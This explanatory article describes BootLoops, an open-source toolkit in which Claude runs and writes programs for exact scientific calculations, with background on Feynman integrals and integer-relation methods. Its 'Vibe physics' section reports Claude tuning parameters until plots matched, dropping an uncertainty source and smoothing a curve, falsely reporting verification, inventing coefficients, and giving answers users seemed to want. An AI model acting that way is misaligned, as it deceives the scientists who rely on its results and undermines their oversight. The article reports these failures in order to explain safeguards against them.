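# BootLoops: an open-source toolkit for exact scientific calculations with Claude

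## Where BootLoops came from and what it is for

BootLoops is an open-source collection of programs for exact and error-bounded calculation in the sciences. A large language model runs the programs and writes new ones when a problem needs them, while a person sets the targets and standards. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University, built the collection with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and released version 1.0 on 1 October 2026. He published a technical overview, *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), and a guest essay on Anthropic's science blog, *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), alongside it.

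The code is on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, under the account BootLoops-ai. It carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as the copyright notice stays with it. The French trade site Goodtech reported these terms in *Cessez d'apprendre Python*, as did DeepTech深科技 in a longer Chinese account, *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026). Some of the programs are modified copies of other groups' open-source software and keep their original licences. No required step needs Mathematica, the commercial algebra system in which other physicists first wrote several of the borrowed packages.

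The toolkit exists because a problem and the method for solving it often belong to different fields. Particle physicists, for example, have spent decades on Feynman integrals, each of which gives one contribution to the probability of a particle process. Biologists who compare evolutionary trees need the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the data under a hypothesis, averaged over the hypothesis's unknown parameters. Both are the same kind of integral, so the physicists' methods work on the biologists' problem. Few people know both subjects, but a language model has been trained on the literature of both. Schwartz describes BootLoops's contribution as putting working programs from many fields in one place, where a model can apply methods from one field to problems in another. He doesn't claim that any of its ingredients are new.

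### Agents, harnesses and exact calculations

An agent here is a language model that repeatedly issues commands, reads their output and decides what to do next. Unlike a chatbot, which can only hand over a program it has written, an agent can run the program, read the error message, fix the code and run it again. The harness is the software, tools and instructions through which a person operates the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general-purpose harnesses for programming, and BootLoops is a specialised one for calculation.

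Other groups had already built harnesses for science. Schwartz mentions FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its proposals, and The AI Scientist, which takes a machine-learning project from idea to written paper. He describes such systems as aimed at autonomous science, whereas BootLoops is for a model that works under human supervision. He also says people can use it with any language model and inside other harnesses such as Codex. Goodtech and DeepTech深科技 both repeated this. But the computations in the overview paper all come from Claude, so they do not show how well another model would do with the toolkit.

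Here, an exact calculation is one that produces an exact number or formula, a complete list of cases, or a value with a proven error bound. Much of scientific computing produces weaker results.

One common substitute for exact calculation is the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. To estimate π, a program can scatter points at random over a square and measure the share that lands inside a quarter circle. A million points typically give π to within about 0.002. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so each further digit takes a hundred times as many, and thirty digits would take more than 10<sup>60</sup>. A suitable series for π, with a proven bound on the terms left out, gives thirty digits almost at once. Another difficulty is that a Monte Carlo error bar comes from the same random sample as the estimate. Biologists have compared evolutionary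 trees this way for thirty years, and Schwartz points out that their error bars are themselves estimates.

Ordinary computer arithmetic involves no chance, but it introduces rounding errors. Most programs store numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of leading digits (about sixteen in the usual format) and an exponent, and they round after every operation. In that format, adding 1 to 10<sup>16</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0 instead of 1. Such errors can grow through a long calculation without any sign in the output. The usual precaution is to compute with more digits than seem necessary, but that gives no bound on how many of them are correct, and a single subtraction of two nearly equal numbers can cancel thirty digits.

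Some of the exact results BootLoops produces are closed forms, meaning explicit formulas in named functions and constants. The evidence for these formulas is numerical. Each must agree with a separate evaluation of the same integral to at least thirty digits, but Schwartz says explicitly that such agreement is not a symbolic proof. Goodtech's statement that every numerical result comes with a traceable error certificate is therefore too strong.

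### The "Vibe physics" project

BootLoops grew out of an earlier experiment that produced a paper, though the process went badly. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, through a complete research paper in theoretical physics. He described the experiment the following March in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a post on the same blog. Under the experiment's rules, he could give Claude only text prompts and could not edit any files. He could not paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by the competing models GPT and Gemini.

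The subject was the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles when an electron and a positron collide. The standard approximations break down at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student that he was confident he could solve alone, so that he could check every step. The leading models all failed when he asked them for the whole paper in a single prompt. He then had three models draft a plan, merged the drafts into 102 tasks, and had Claude work through them one at a time, writing a summary of each to a file it could consult later.

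By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and Schwartz found the problems only when he read it closely. Where plots disagreed, Claude had adjusted parameters until they matched instead of looking for the error. One figure had an uncertainty band around the predicted curve to show how far off the prediction could be. Schwartz had asked for a band built from three standard sources of uncertainty, but Claude dropped one because its effect looked too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The resulting band did not measure the prediction's uncertainty, and readers could not have known this from the figure.

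The most serious mistake was even less visible. The whole paper depended on a factorization formula, which splits the calculation into pieces that a physicist can compute separately. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice this right away and needed hours to confirm it, but correcting it then took one short prompt.

Claude was of limited use in checking its own work. When asked to verify its formulas against known limits, it produced documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. Checks by other models worked better. GPT and Claude caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But Schwartz found a few places where Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed the same terms, so agreement between models was encouraging but did not guarantee a correct result.

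The final paper came out on 5 January 2026, after more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. This large saving in time depended on a supervisor who could have done the calculation himself. After three days, someone without his training would have had a draft that looked finished and little reason to doubt it.

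### From correcting Claude to choosing its problems

The March post includes a list of what Claude does well and badly. Schwartz credits it with tireless repetition, routine calculus and algebra, working code, and the ability to combine results from many papers. The list of weaknesses is longer:

- It drifts back to textbook conventions when a project uses unusual ones.
- It reports that it has verified something when it has not.
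- It stops looking after it finds one error.
- It loses track of the larger goal and can handle only small steps.
- It needs detailed instructions to make a plot readable.
- Under pressure it gives the answer that the user seems to want.

He adds one general shortcoming, which he calls taste: the sense, before starting, of which lines of research might lead somewhere.

Instructions helped with some of this. Schwartz told Claude in its configuration file to show each calculation or admit that it did not know, and repeated "check again" until nothing new turned up. By the time of the October essay, he had changed his approach. As DeepTech深科技 retells it, he remembered the December collaboration as an ordeal in which he had to keep rewriting sentences and steering the model away from dead ends. He compares the problem to an impedance mismatch, the physics term for two systems that each work well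 but pass little energy to each other when joined. Scientists want a colleague who thinks like one, but in his view Claude and GPT are good at science without being scientists.

Schwartz responded by looking for what he calls "Claude-shaped" problems, the ones that best suit the abilities of current language models. A typical example is a question that has stalled in one field although mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists have long had a method for it. Solving it takes broad knowledge, fast reading and a lot of code, all of which Claude can provide, and less of the judgment Claude lacks. In the overview paper, Schwartz describes the aim as combining existing knowledge rather than pushing out the deepest boundaries in any one direction.

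Feynman integrals fit this description well. The methods for them require heavy programming and draw on mathematics, physics and computer science, and hardly anyone has mastered all three. Most importantly, given what had happened in December, anyone can check an answer by running two scripts and comparing the formula with the original integral digit by digit. According to DeepTech深科技, the BootLoops website openly presents its acceptance standard as a protection against cheating by the AI. A model that can smooth a curve to make it look right still cannot make a wrong formula match the integral to thirty digits.

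Work on the toolkit began in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. The model was known for its skill in cybersecurity, and Schwartz wanted to see whether that skill would carry over to scientific computing. Its first task was to bring together methods that physicists had scattered across four programming languages, and to write code for methods that existed only in published papers. DeepTech深科技 reports that Claude took about twenty minutes to reproduce the results of one of Schwartz's own papers. Schwartz had spent weeks writing the original program. Claude also pointed out that one of his steps was inefficient and supplied a better algorithm he had not known.

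The better algorithm is the more interesting part of that test, because an improvement that the original author missed is harder to explain by copying. Reproducing a published paper quickly shows programming skill more than research skill, since the paper supplies both the method and the answer. The comparison with December is limited because Schwartz had both a new way of choosing problems and a much stronger model, and readers can't tell from his account how much each contributed.

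Schwartz still had to direct Claude, which tended to stay with the simplest class of functions, logarithms and their relatives, until he pushed it towards harder integrals that involve elliptic functions. As the toolkit grew, he also prompted Claude to search for problems outside physics, as Zinner (2026) describes in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*. That search led to, among other things, a twenty-year-old equation about the mix of tree species in forests. Schwartz could tell at once when a breakthrough Claude announced in physics was nonsense, as it often was, but he couldn't do this in other fields, so he began to bring in specialists. The connections Claude found were often technically correct but unremarkable to people in the field.

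### Scale and funding

Over three months, Schwartz, 19 collaborators and Claude worked through about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, including cosmology, ecology, population genetics, economics and linguistics. Many of the manuscripts are companion papers on the project's own website. The project produced roughly one manuscript for every eleven candidates, and Schwartz was looking for problems that suited the model, so the total is a poor guide to how often the toolkit would help with a question from a scientist outside the project.

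Some of the work from this period involves no exact integrals. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. This is Claude-shaped work in the wider sense because it involves a great deal of reading and rerunning, and there are published numbers to compare the results against.

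Anthropic, which sells Claude, paid for BootLoops and published the essay about it. Schwartz discloses the funding in the overview paper and states that the toolkit is not an official Anthropic project and that the company does not endorse its results or views. The economics paper has a similar notice, which adds that Schwartz worked on that project as a contractor for Anthropic. These ties matter most for claims that rest on Schwartz's word, such as the twenty-minute reproduction, and least for the formulas and code, which anyone can download and run. AI wrote the package, apart from the modified copies of public programs, and a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, helped write the overview paper. Schwartz takes full responsibility for both.

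## How the work is divided between Claude and the programs

In a BootLoops project, a person first decides what to calculate and what will count as an answer. They might want a closed form for a Feynman integral that agrees with a separate evaluation to at least thirty digits, or the evidence for each of two competing evolutionary trees as an exact fraction. Claude then plans the calculation and runs the programs, which do the mathematics. The programs are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, whereas a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

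### One project from start to finish

Claude begins with the instruction files that come with the toolkit. According to Schwartz's overview paper, these files explain what each program does, when to use it, what its output means and how to test the answer. They come with protocols for good working practice. One is to test a method before using it on real data, by hiding a known answer in a test case and checking whether the method finds it. Another is to record the source and precision of every reference value, so that Claude doesn't later use a number accurate to twenty digits in a fit that needs a hundred.

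Suppose the target belongs to a new family of Feynman integrals, a group built from the same factors raised to different whole-number powers. Claude first works out which geometric shape underlies the family, because the shape determines which functions can appear in the answer. A sphere leads to logarithms and their relatives, while an elliptic curve, shaped like the surface of a doughnut, leads to less familiar functions. Claude then proposes candidate functions and runs a series of programs that reduce the family to its master integrals (the finite set from which all the others follow), calculate those to high precision and fit the candidates to the values. The programs share file formats, so the output of one can go straight into the next. After each step, Claude reads the output and decides whether to continue or try something else.

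When the toolkit has no program for a step, Claude is instructed to look for an existing program it can extend, and to write a new one only if that fails. Claude tests the new routine on cases with known answers before adding it to the toolkit. One step that lacked a program was listing the candidate functions. Public programs could already find the points where an integral is singular, meaning that it becomes infinite or stops varying smoothly, but Schwartz found none that could turn those points into a list of candidate functions with unknown coefficients. The toolkit therefore includes two new programs for this, Landau Alphabet and Ansatzer.

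The project ends with the test the person chose at the start. If a formula fails, there may still be a weaker result to report, such as a numerical value with a proven error bound or a proof that no function of the proposed kind equals the integral.

### Why Claude never supplies a number

The most important rule is that programs, not Claude, do every numerical and symbolic calculation. A language model writes by predicting which word fragment is likely to come next, so it can produce a convincing string of digits without having calculated anything.

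The textbook integral of −ln(1 − *x*)/*x* from 0 to 1 shows how the rule works. Claude could suggest that the answer probably involves π², the square of ln 2, or a plain fraction. A numerical program would evaluate the integral to fifty digits, beginning 1.6449340668. A second program would look for an integer relation, which is a set of whole numbers, not all zero, that makes a weighted sum of the integral and the suggested constants equal zero. It would find that six times the integral minus π² is zero, so the integral is π²/6. A third program could then compare the two to a hundred digits. Claude could also have recalled this answer correctly, but the procedure with programs still works for an integral that nobody has published, where Claude would have no answer to recall.

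Under the rule, a coefficient has to come from a program that someone else can rerun. This prevents one of the failures in Schwartz's December experiment, when Claude "verified" its formulas with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It also prevents slips in long algebraic derivations and the use of constants that Claude half remembers from the literature.

Other failures from December could still happen. Claude had copied a formula from the wrong physical system, and a program would evaluate that formula to a hundred digits without an error message. To catch one version of this mistake, a program checks before a reduction starts that the family of integrals matches the Feynman diagram (the drawing of the particle process) it is supposed to represent. Claude could also write a program that smooths an inconvenient curve, and every number in the resulting plot would still come from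 a program.

Claude chooses the candidate functions and the programs, and often writes the code. Schwartz's claim that no result rests on the model's judgment is therefore fair for the final comparison of digits but too strong for the earlier work. With Feynman integrals, a bad choice of functions will normally produce a formula that fails the thirty-digit test, but other kinds of calculation need other tests.

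### The nine classes of program

Schwartz sorts the programs into nine classes by what they do. The first five in the table below come from work on Feynman integrals, although some of their programs have since proved useful elsewhere.

| Class | What the programs do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction engines | Rewrite thousands or even millions of related integrals in terms of a few master integrals | Kira, a public program with patches for speed |
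| Singularities and geometry | Find where an integral can be singular and which kinds of function its answer can contain | SOFIA, a Mathematica package translated into the language Julia |
| Differential equations and transport | Find the equations an integral satisfies and use them to carry a known value from one point to another | Annihilator, new |
| Evaluators | Calculate integrals and special functions to hundreds of digits | Eichler, new, based on published methods |
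| Closure and naming | Recognise a long decimal as a combination of known constants, or show that no combination with small enough coefficients exists | PSLQ, a published algorithm |
| Ball arithmetic | Store each number as a midpoint and a radius, where the radius is a proven bound on the error | Baller, new, built on the public library Arb |
| Evidence and statistics | Calculate the Bayesian evidence for a tree or other statistical model, exactly or within proven bounds | Mixalot, new, for data that may come from several populations |
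| Enumeration and audits | List every possible case with a proof that none is missing, and recompute published figures from their original inputs | Terrier, new, for counting possibilities in string theory |
| Integrity | Check the output of the other eight classes | Gatekeeper, new |

Four of the nine classes (differential equations, evidence, enumeration and integrity) contain no outside software. Most of the toolkit is new code, including roughly a hundred programs for Feynman integrals. Some of these deal with practical problems more than mathematical ones. For example, before a reduction runs, Seedling predicts how much memory it will need, which matters when a family contains millions of integrals.

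### Four ways a program enters the toolkit

Claude **ported** some programs, which means it translated them to run on different software. SOFIA and another package, Blade, were originally written for Mathematica. Their authors wrote the physics code, which calls Mathematica's built-in routines for general tasks such as high-precision arithmetic, linear algebra and numerical integration. Claude wrote open replacements for these routines in C++ and Julia, using standard published algorithms, and then translated the physics code to call the replacements. The physics algorithms are still those of the original authors. Schwartz states that nobody tried to reverse-engineer Mathematica's routines.

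Because every layer of the program is open source, Claude can read and change all of it, and users don't need a Mathematica licence. When a calculation to several hundred digits fails, the cause may be a general routine for arithmetic or for solving equations, and Mathematica's code for these routines is closed.

A translation can also introduce errors that are hard to see. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code plugin that addresses this problem. Claude first turns the old program's behaviour into testable rules, and a person approves the plan. After the rewrite, Claude runs both versions on the same inputs and checks that the results agree within stated tolerances. It also inserts deliberate bugs to see whether the tests catch them. Schwartz does not describe a comparison like this for SOFIA or Blade, but the toolkit includes a program called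 Leviathan that calculates the singular points independently and could therefore expose a mistake in the SOFIA port.

BootLoops includes other programs as **forks**, which are full copies of an open-source project with changes added. Claude made a fork when a public program reached its limits in the middle of a problem. For example, AMFlow.cpp calculates Feynman integrals numerically by solving differential equations. At very high precision, its solver had to separate families of solutions that nearly coincide, so Claude rebuilt that part. Because a fork leaves the original code intact, BootLoops can offer its changes to the original developers.

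A third group consists of **methods that existed only in papers**. Physicists and mathematicians often publish an algorithm without usable code, and a reader may need weeks to write that code. Eichler and Mixalot both come from such papers, Eichler from the theory of modular forms (unusually symmetric functions) and Mixalot from algebraic statistics.

Finally, Claude wrote some programs **from scratch** because nothing suitable existed. These include Landau Alphabet, Ansatzer, and ERAS, a routine for ball arithmetic. Claude wrote ERAS during a statistical calculation in which the ordinary method gave error bounds that were correct but far too wide to use.

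### How the toolkit improves while Claude stays the same

Eichler was first written to evaluate a single function. Claude extended it to a family of elliptic curves, and later to K3 surfaces and Calabi–Yau manifolds, the higher-dimensional shapes that appear in harder Feynman integrals. Each extension was smaller than a new program would have been because it built on the earlier code.

Annihilator searches for an annihilating operator, which is a differential or recurrence equation that a given function or sequence satisfies. For example, in the sequence of factorials 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on, the *n*th term is *n* times the one before it, so this rule and the first term are enough to calculate the rest. Annihilator finds such rules in much harder cases and proves that no rule of lower order exists.

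Claude wrote Annihilator for Feynman integrals, where a rule connects integrals whose powers differ by whole numbers. Claude then used the program unchanged to compare evolutionary trees. There, the powers are counts of how often each pattern appears in the DNA, and the rule connects the evidence for one set of counts to the evidence for another. This reuse is the best support in the overview paper for Schwartz's claim that a shared toolkit can move methods between fields, because running the same program on both problems shows that they share the same mathematics. Annihilator also helped settle a question from 1939 about random walks on a cubic lattice, by proving that a long-sought type of formula does not exist.

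Claude's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are set during training and stay fixed throughout a BootLoops project, so what Claude works out on one problem is available for the next only if it is in the code or documentation. Schwartz calls BootLoops a "living harness" for this reason. This has an advantage over retraining a model, because people can read the changes, test them and remove any that prove wrong. However, an undetected bug in a shared program can affect every later project that uses it.

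Because the improvements are separate from Claude, another model should be able to use them if it can read the instruction files and run commands. Goodtech also lists Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, as a place to run the toolkit. A weaker model could still choose the wrong program or misread its output.

### How much other systems leave to people

BootLoops leaves more to its user than most other AI systems for science. With FunSearch, a person defines the problem and supplies a program that scores the model's proposals, so nobody has to judge each one. This has produced new results in extremal combinatorics, which studies how large a collection can get before it must contain some pattern. FunSearch works well when a program can score the answers, but many scientific questions can't be scored this way.

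The AI Scientist leaves even less to people, since the model also comes up with the research idea. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers a similar range of work in biology. Its agents searched the literature, formed a hypothesis, designed experiments and analysed the data. They proposed a drug for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease. People still had to carry out the laboratory experiments, which supported the proposal.

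Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, is the tool most similar to BootLoops. Anthropic advertises on its *Claude Science beta* page that the workbench runs an analysis and records every step. The user chooses the task and can leave much of the rest to Claude. In *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), a researcher at the University of Virginia gave it a literature review and a small data project that had been waiting for over a year. Claude Science worked for a couple of hours without intervention, though it didn't complete everything at the first attempt. A scientist can run BootLoops inside Claude Science, so the two don't compete directly.

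With BootLoops, the person keeps control of the question, the target and the standard of proof. Schwartz also says the toolkit is easy to use even for someone who doesn't fully understand how the programs work. These two ideas are in tension, because a person's supervision is only as good as their knowledge of the subject. A biologist with no training in Feynman integrals can see that two numbers agree to thirty digits, but may not be able to tell whether Claude calculated the right integral. This is one reason to involve specialists.

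### What the toolkit adds to Claude alone

The finished calculations show what Claude can do with BootLoops, but not how many of them it could have done without the toolkit, since a capable model can write its own programs. The direct way to find out how much difference BootLoops makes would be to give Claude the same problems with and without it, and compare the success rate, time and cost. Schwartz reports no such experiment, and nobody else appears to have published one.

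*Vibes, meet rigor* (2026), a talk at the scientific programming conference SciPy, described a test of how well language models write code for Starsim, a framework for simulating the spread of disease. The researchers tried several models with different combinations of specialised tools and instructions. Claude Opus did best, but access to tools improved performance more than choosing the best model did. BootLoops also combines programs with instructions, so it may well help in a similar way. But knowing how to use a particular framework is a different skill from finding an unknown formula, so the size of the effect could be very different.

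A calculation from the same summer shows how far Claude can get without BootLoops. It was of a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to work out the probability of a particle process. They calculate amplitudes as a series of corrections called loops, and the work grows exponentially with the number of loops, so most calculations stop at two or three. Lance Dixon of Stanford University and SLAC, a US national laboratory, and his collaborators had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023 for six particles in a simplified theory called planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills.

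In August 2026, the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel, who used to work in this field, wrote on his blog that AI would impress him if it solved one of the field's outstanding problems with computing power that an ordinary academic could afford. Nine loops was on his list. Von Hippel (2026) explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that he wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of computation, since he had tried similar calculations and knew what they involved. The difficulty of finding a new idea is almost impossible to judge in advance. By the end of the month, two physicists at Anthropic told him that Claude had done it.

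The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* described the run in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026). The physicists used Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, inside Claude Science. They described the problem in one sentence, then asked only for a progress report every few hours. Claude worked for several days with the bootstrap method that Dixon and others developed, which starts from all the functions the answer could be and uses physical constraints to rule out the wrong ones. BootLoops applies the same idea to one integral at a time instead of a whole amplitude.

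Nothing indicates that BootLoops was involved in this. The harness was Claude Science, the run finished about a month before BootLoops came out, and Schwartz's overview paper does not mention the nine-loop result.

Claude did the calculation by two independent routes, and more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients agreed between them. 张 puts the cost at about $1,000 to $2,000 per route and a few thousand dollars in total. The agreement is strong evidence against a random slip, but Claude chose both routes and could have made the same wrong assumption in each, so Dixon's independent verification is important. The team also put the files on Zenodo, a public archive, where other physicists can check them.

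Von Hippel thought the result was useful but not astonishing. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), on his blog 4gravitons, he points out that physicists had refined the recipe over several papers, and that another group got most of the answer at about the same time with much less help from AI. He had expected nine loops to need either a new technique or far more computing power, but it needed neither. Anthropic paid him for his time on the guest post, and he had not seen the logs of the run. He found the account believable partly because other scientists have access to the same model and would soon discover any exaggeration.

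When a method is already well documented, Claude can sometimes write everything it needs without a specialised toolkit. According to 4gravitons, the language model used at least 90 percent of the computing power for the run, and the calculation itself used the rest. He estimates that the job took about ten times as much computing power as it would have if a person had written the code. A toolkit of tested programs like BootLoops could reduce the language model's share, because Claude would not have to write and debug the same routines for every new problem. The saving would be greatest for a series of related calculations and smallest for a single problem that needs mostly new code.

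## Computing a Feynman integral in closed form

Physicists calculate how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome by adding up contributions from Feynman diagrams. Each diagram shows one way the process could happen, with lines for the particles and points where they meet. When lines form a closed loop, any amount of momentum can flow around it, so the diagram's contribution is an integral over all possible values of that momentum. Each internal line puts a factor of 1/(*q*² − *m*²), called a propagator, into the integral, where *q* is the line's momentum and *m* is its particle's mass. The result depends on the masses and on quantities that describe the collision, such as *s*, the square of its total energy.

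Many of these integrals are infinite in four dimensions of space and time, so physicists work in 4 − 2ε dimensions, where ε is a small number, and expand the answer in powers of ε. The infinities become terms such as 1/ε, which cancel in predictions of measurable quantities. The aim is to find a formula for each remaining term as a function of the energies and masses.

### Why a formula is worth having

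The bubble is one of the simplest diagrams with a loop. One particle splits into two, which then rejoin. If both have mass 1, and space and time together have two dimensions instead of four, the integral becomes

*B*(*s*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> d*x* / (1 − *s* *x*(1 − *x*)).

At *s* = 2, a numerical program gives 1.5707963268, which is π/2. For any *s* between 0 and 4, the closed form is

*B*(*s*) = 4 arctan(√(*s*/(4 − *s*))) / √(*s*(4 − *s*)).

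Anyone with a pocket calculator can use the formula to find *B* at any energy in this range. The formula also shows that *B* grows without limit as *s* approaches 4, where the collision has just enough energy to create two real particles of mass 1. Related diagrams behave differently at this threshold, and a table of values could easily miss the differences. The two-loop version also grows without limit, but only logarithmically, as *The three- and four-loop equal-mass sunset integrals and local Calabi–Yau fourfolds* (2026) explains. The three- and four-loop versions stay finite, but their slope is not continuous there.

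Speed matters because a prediction for a particle collider needs each integral at many combinations of energy and angle. *Loop Integrals Numerical Evaluation with LINE* (Ronca, 2025) divides the numerical methods into two groups. Monte Carlo programs need no extra input but take a lot of computation for every point. Series methods are more efficient but require a differential equation and a known starting value.

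### Reducing a family to its master integrals

Every Feynman integral can take the same general form as the bubble:

*I*(*s*) = ∫ *P*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *s*)<sup>*p*<sub>1</sub></sup> *P*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *s*)<sup>*p*<sub>2</sub></sup> ⋯ d*x*.

Here *x* stands for one or more variables that range over a fixed region, and the *P*s are polynomials that a program can generate from the diagram. The powers depend on the number of loops, the dimension and how often each propagator appears. The bubble has a single polynomial, 1 − *s* *x*(1 − *x*), raised to the power −1.

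Let *B*<sub>2</sub> be the bubble integral with its denominator squared, which makes it another member of the same family. Integration by parts, the calculus rule that moves a derivative from one factor of an integral to another, gives

*B*<sub>2</sub> = 2(*B* + 1)/(4 − *s*).

At *s* = 2 this gives *B*<sub>2</sub> = 1 + π/2 without a separate integration. The cube and all higher powers follow in the same way. The master integrals of this family are *B* and a simpler integral that equals 1 here.

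Real families need far more work. A reduction program such as Kira generates and solves a huge system of linear equations between the integrals. For one of the largest families in BootLoops, a two-loop diagram with five external particles, 98 master integrals remain. In *Symbolic syzygy-constrained reduction rules for Feynman integrals and the LoopIn framework*, Smith (2026) avoids the large system of equations by applying rules directly to each integral. Smith also uses the method on integrals for pairs of spinning black holes, where it is much faster than earlier reductions.

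Reduction also produces differential equations. The derivative of *B* with respect to *s* is a combination of *B* and *B*<sub>2</sub>, and replacing *B*<sub>2</sub> by the expression above gives

*s*(4 − *s*) d*B*/d*s* + (2 − *s*)*B* = 2.

Every family has a system of equations like this for its master integrals. Auxiliary-mass flow, the numerical method BootLoops uses most often to check formulas, depends on these systems. Xiao Liu and Yan-Qing Ma released it as the Mathematica package AMFlow in 2022. The method adds an extra mass to the propagators, which changes the 1 in the bubble's denominator to 1 + η. When η is very large, the integral barely depends on *s* and is close to 1/η. Solving a differential equation in η from there to η = 0 gives the original integral. This can give hundreds of digits at a chosen point without a closed form.

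### Singular points and geometry

A program can find where a Feynman integral might be singular before calculating the integral. The denominator of the bubble is zero at two values of *x*, which move as *s* changes. Usually the path of integration can bend around them in the complex plane. But at *s* = 4 they meet at *x* = 1/2 from opposite sides of the path and trap it between them. At *s* = 0 they go to infinity, so *s* = 0 is also a candidate singularity. Physicists call all such points Landau singularities, after Lev Landau.

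To find the geometric shape that determines the kind of function in the answer, programs calculate the maximal cut. This is a simpler version of the integral that keeps only the contribution from where every propagator becomes infinite at once. For the bubble, the cut is proportional to 1/√(*s*(4 − *s*)), an algebraic expression. For the sunrise, a two-loop diagram in which three lines connect two points, the cut is an integral of 1/√*Q*(*x*), where *Q* is a polynomial of degree four.

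That square root leads to the elliptic curve. If *x* and *y* are complex numbers, the solutions of *y*² = *Q*(*x*) form a surface. It is a sphere if *Q* has degree two, and a torus (a doughnut shape) if *Q* has degree four and no repeated roots. Every closed path on a sphere can shrink to a point, but a path around the hole or the tube of a torus cannot. Integrating along each of these two paths gives a number called a period. The two periods are functions of *s* that no combination of logarithms can reproduce.

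For spheres, the answers are polylogarithms, which generalize the logarithm. In 4gravitons' *Cabinet of Curiosities* (2022), von Hippel explains that physicists know these functions so well that they can sometimes guess an integral without doing it. Harder diagrams involve more complicated shapes. Adding a line to the sunrise gives the three-loop "banana", which involves a K3 surface, and adding another gives the four-loop banana, which involves a Calabi–Yau threefold. (Other physicists call the whole series sunsets.) According to 4gravitons' *Calabi-Yaus for Higgs Phenomenology* (2018), a family of diagrams shaped like train tracks also involves an elliptic curve at two loops and a K3 surface at three.

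### The bootstrap in five stages

In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists tried to work out scattering amplitudes from general principles alone, an approach Geoffrey Chew called the bootstrap. Zhang (2025) notes that the bootstrap had usually worked only in highly symmetric theories, whereas calculating diagrams works in every theory but requires heavy reduction. Zhang expected this to change as physicists learned which functions can appear in individual integrals, and BootLoops uses this information.

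Programs calculate every possible singular point of the integral from its diagram. Landau Alphabet then turns these points into "letters", the algebraic expressions in *s* that can appear inside the logarithms and related functions of the answer. For the bubble, the letters come from the points 0 and 4.

Claude identifies the shape of each master integral from its maximal cut, and Ansatzer lists every allowed function of the right weight, each with an unknown coefficient. A logarithm has weight one, and a dilogarithm, the function *x* + *x*²/4 + *x*³/9 + …, has weight two. The bubble has weight one and only one suitable function, so the candidate formula is *c* arctan(√(*s*/(4 − *s*)))/√(*s*(4 − *s*)), with *c* unknown.

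The formula must satisfy several **exact constraints**. It can have branch points, where a function such as a logarithm or square root has more than one possible value, only at the singularities found earlier. The first branch point must correspond to an energy at which the diagram's particles could really appear. If the answer depends on several variables, differentiating it by one and then another must give the same result in either order. Exchanging two identical lines of the diagram must leave the answer unchanged. In Schwartz's calculations, these constraints cut the list to between 100 and 1,000 unknown coefficients. For polylogarithms, they often determine the answer completely. For example, the bubble's integrand is 1 at *s* = 0, so *B*(0) = 1, which requires *c* = 4.

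If unknown coefficients remain, programs calculate the integral at chosen points to high precision. They use auxiliary-mass flow for polylogarithms. For the harder shapes, they carry the periods along their differential equations with proven error bounds. For example, five hundred unknown two-digit coefficients contain a thousand digits of information, so one forty-digit sample cannot determine them. The calculation then needs many more digits, more points, or both.

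The last stage uses integer relations to turn decimals into exact coefficients and constants. Barrera, Dersy, Schwartz and colleagues had already developed sampling and fitting for integrals whose possible functions are known (*Analytic Regression of Feynman Integrals from High-Precision Numerical Sampling*, 2025). According to IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, treating the samples as simultaneous equations and solving for the coefficients fails because it gives decimal approximations, whose errors grow quickly as the list of functions gets longer. A search for whole numbers uses the fact that the true coefficients are exact fractions, such as −7/3.

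### Telling a relation from a coincidence

The previous section integrated −ln(1 − *x*)/*x* from 0 to 1 and found π²/6. If the integral stops at 1/2, its value is 0.5822405265 to ten digits. Suppose a program has forty digits of this value and of four constants that might be involved: π², (ln 2)², ln 2 and 1. The search algorithms PSLQ and LLL would find the whole-number coefficients 12, −1, 6, 0 and 0, which means that twelve times the integral, minus π², plus six times (ln 2)², equals zero. The integral is therefore π²/12 − (ln 2)²/2.

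Any five numbers satisfy some relation to forty digits if the integer coefficients are large enough. Coefficients up to size *H* give roughly *H*<sup>5</sup> combinations. Their sums spread over a range about *H* wide, so the sum closest to zero is typically about 1/*H*<sup>4</sup>. This minimum falls to 10<sup>−40</sup> when *H* is about 10<sup>10</sup>, so a relation with coefficients that large is not evidence of an exact one. Large coefficients also multiply the rounding errors in the five numbers, which lowers the size at which chance relations begin to about 10<sup>8</sup>.

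A relation with coefficients below 100 is far from either limit. There are about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> combinations of that size, and the probability that any of them vanishes by chance to the available precision is less than 10<sup>−28</sup>.

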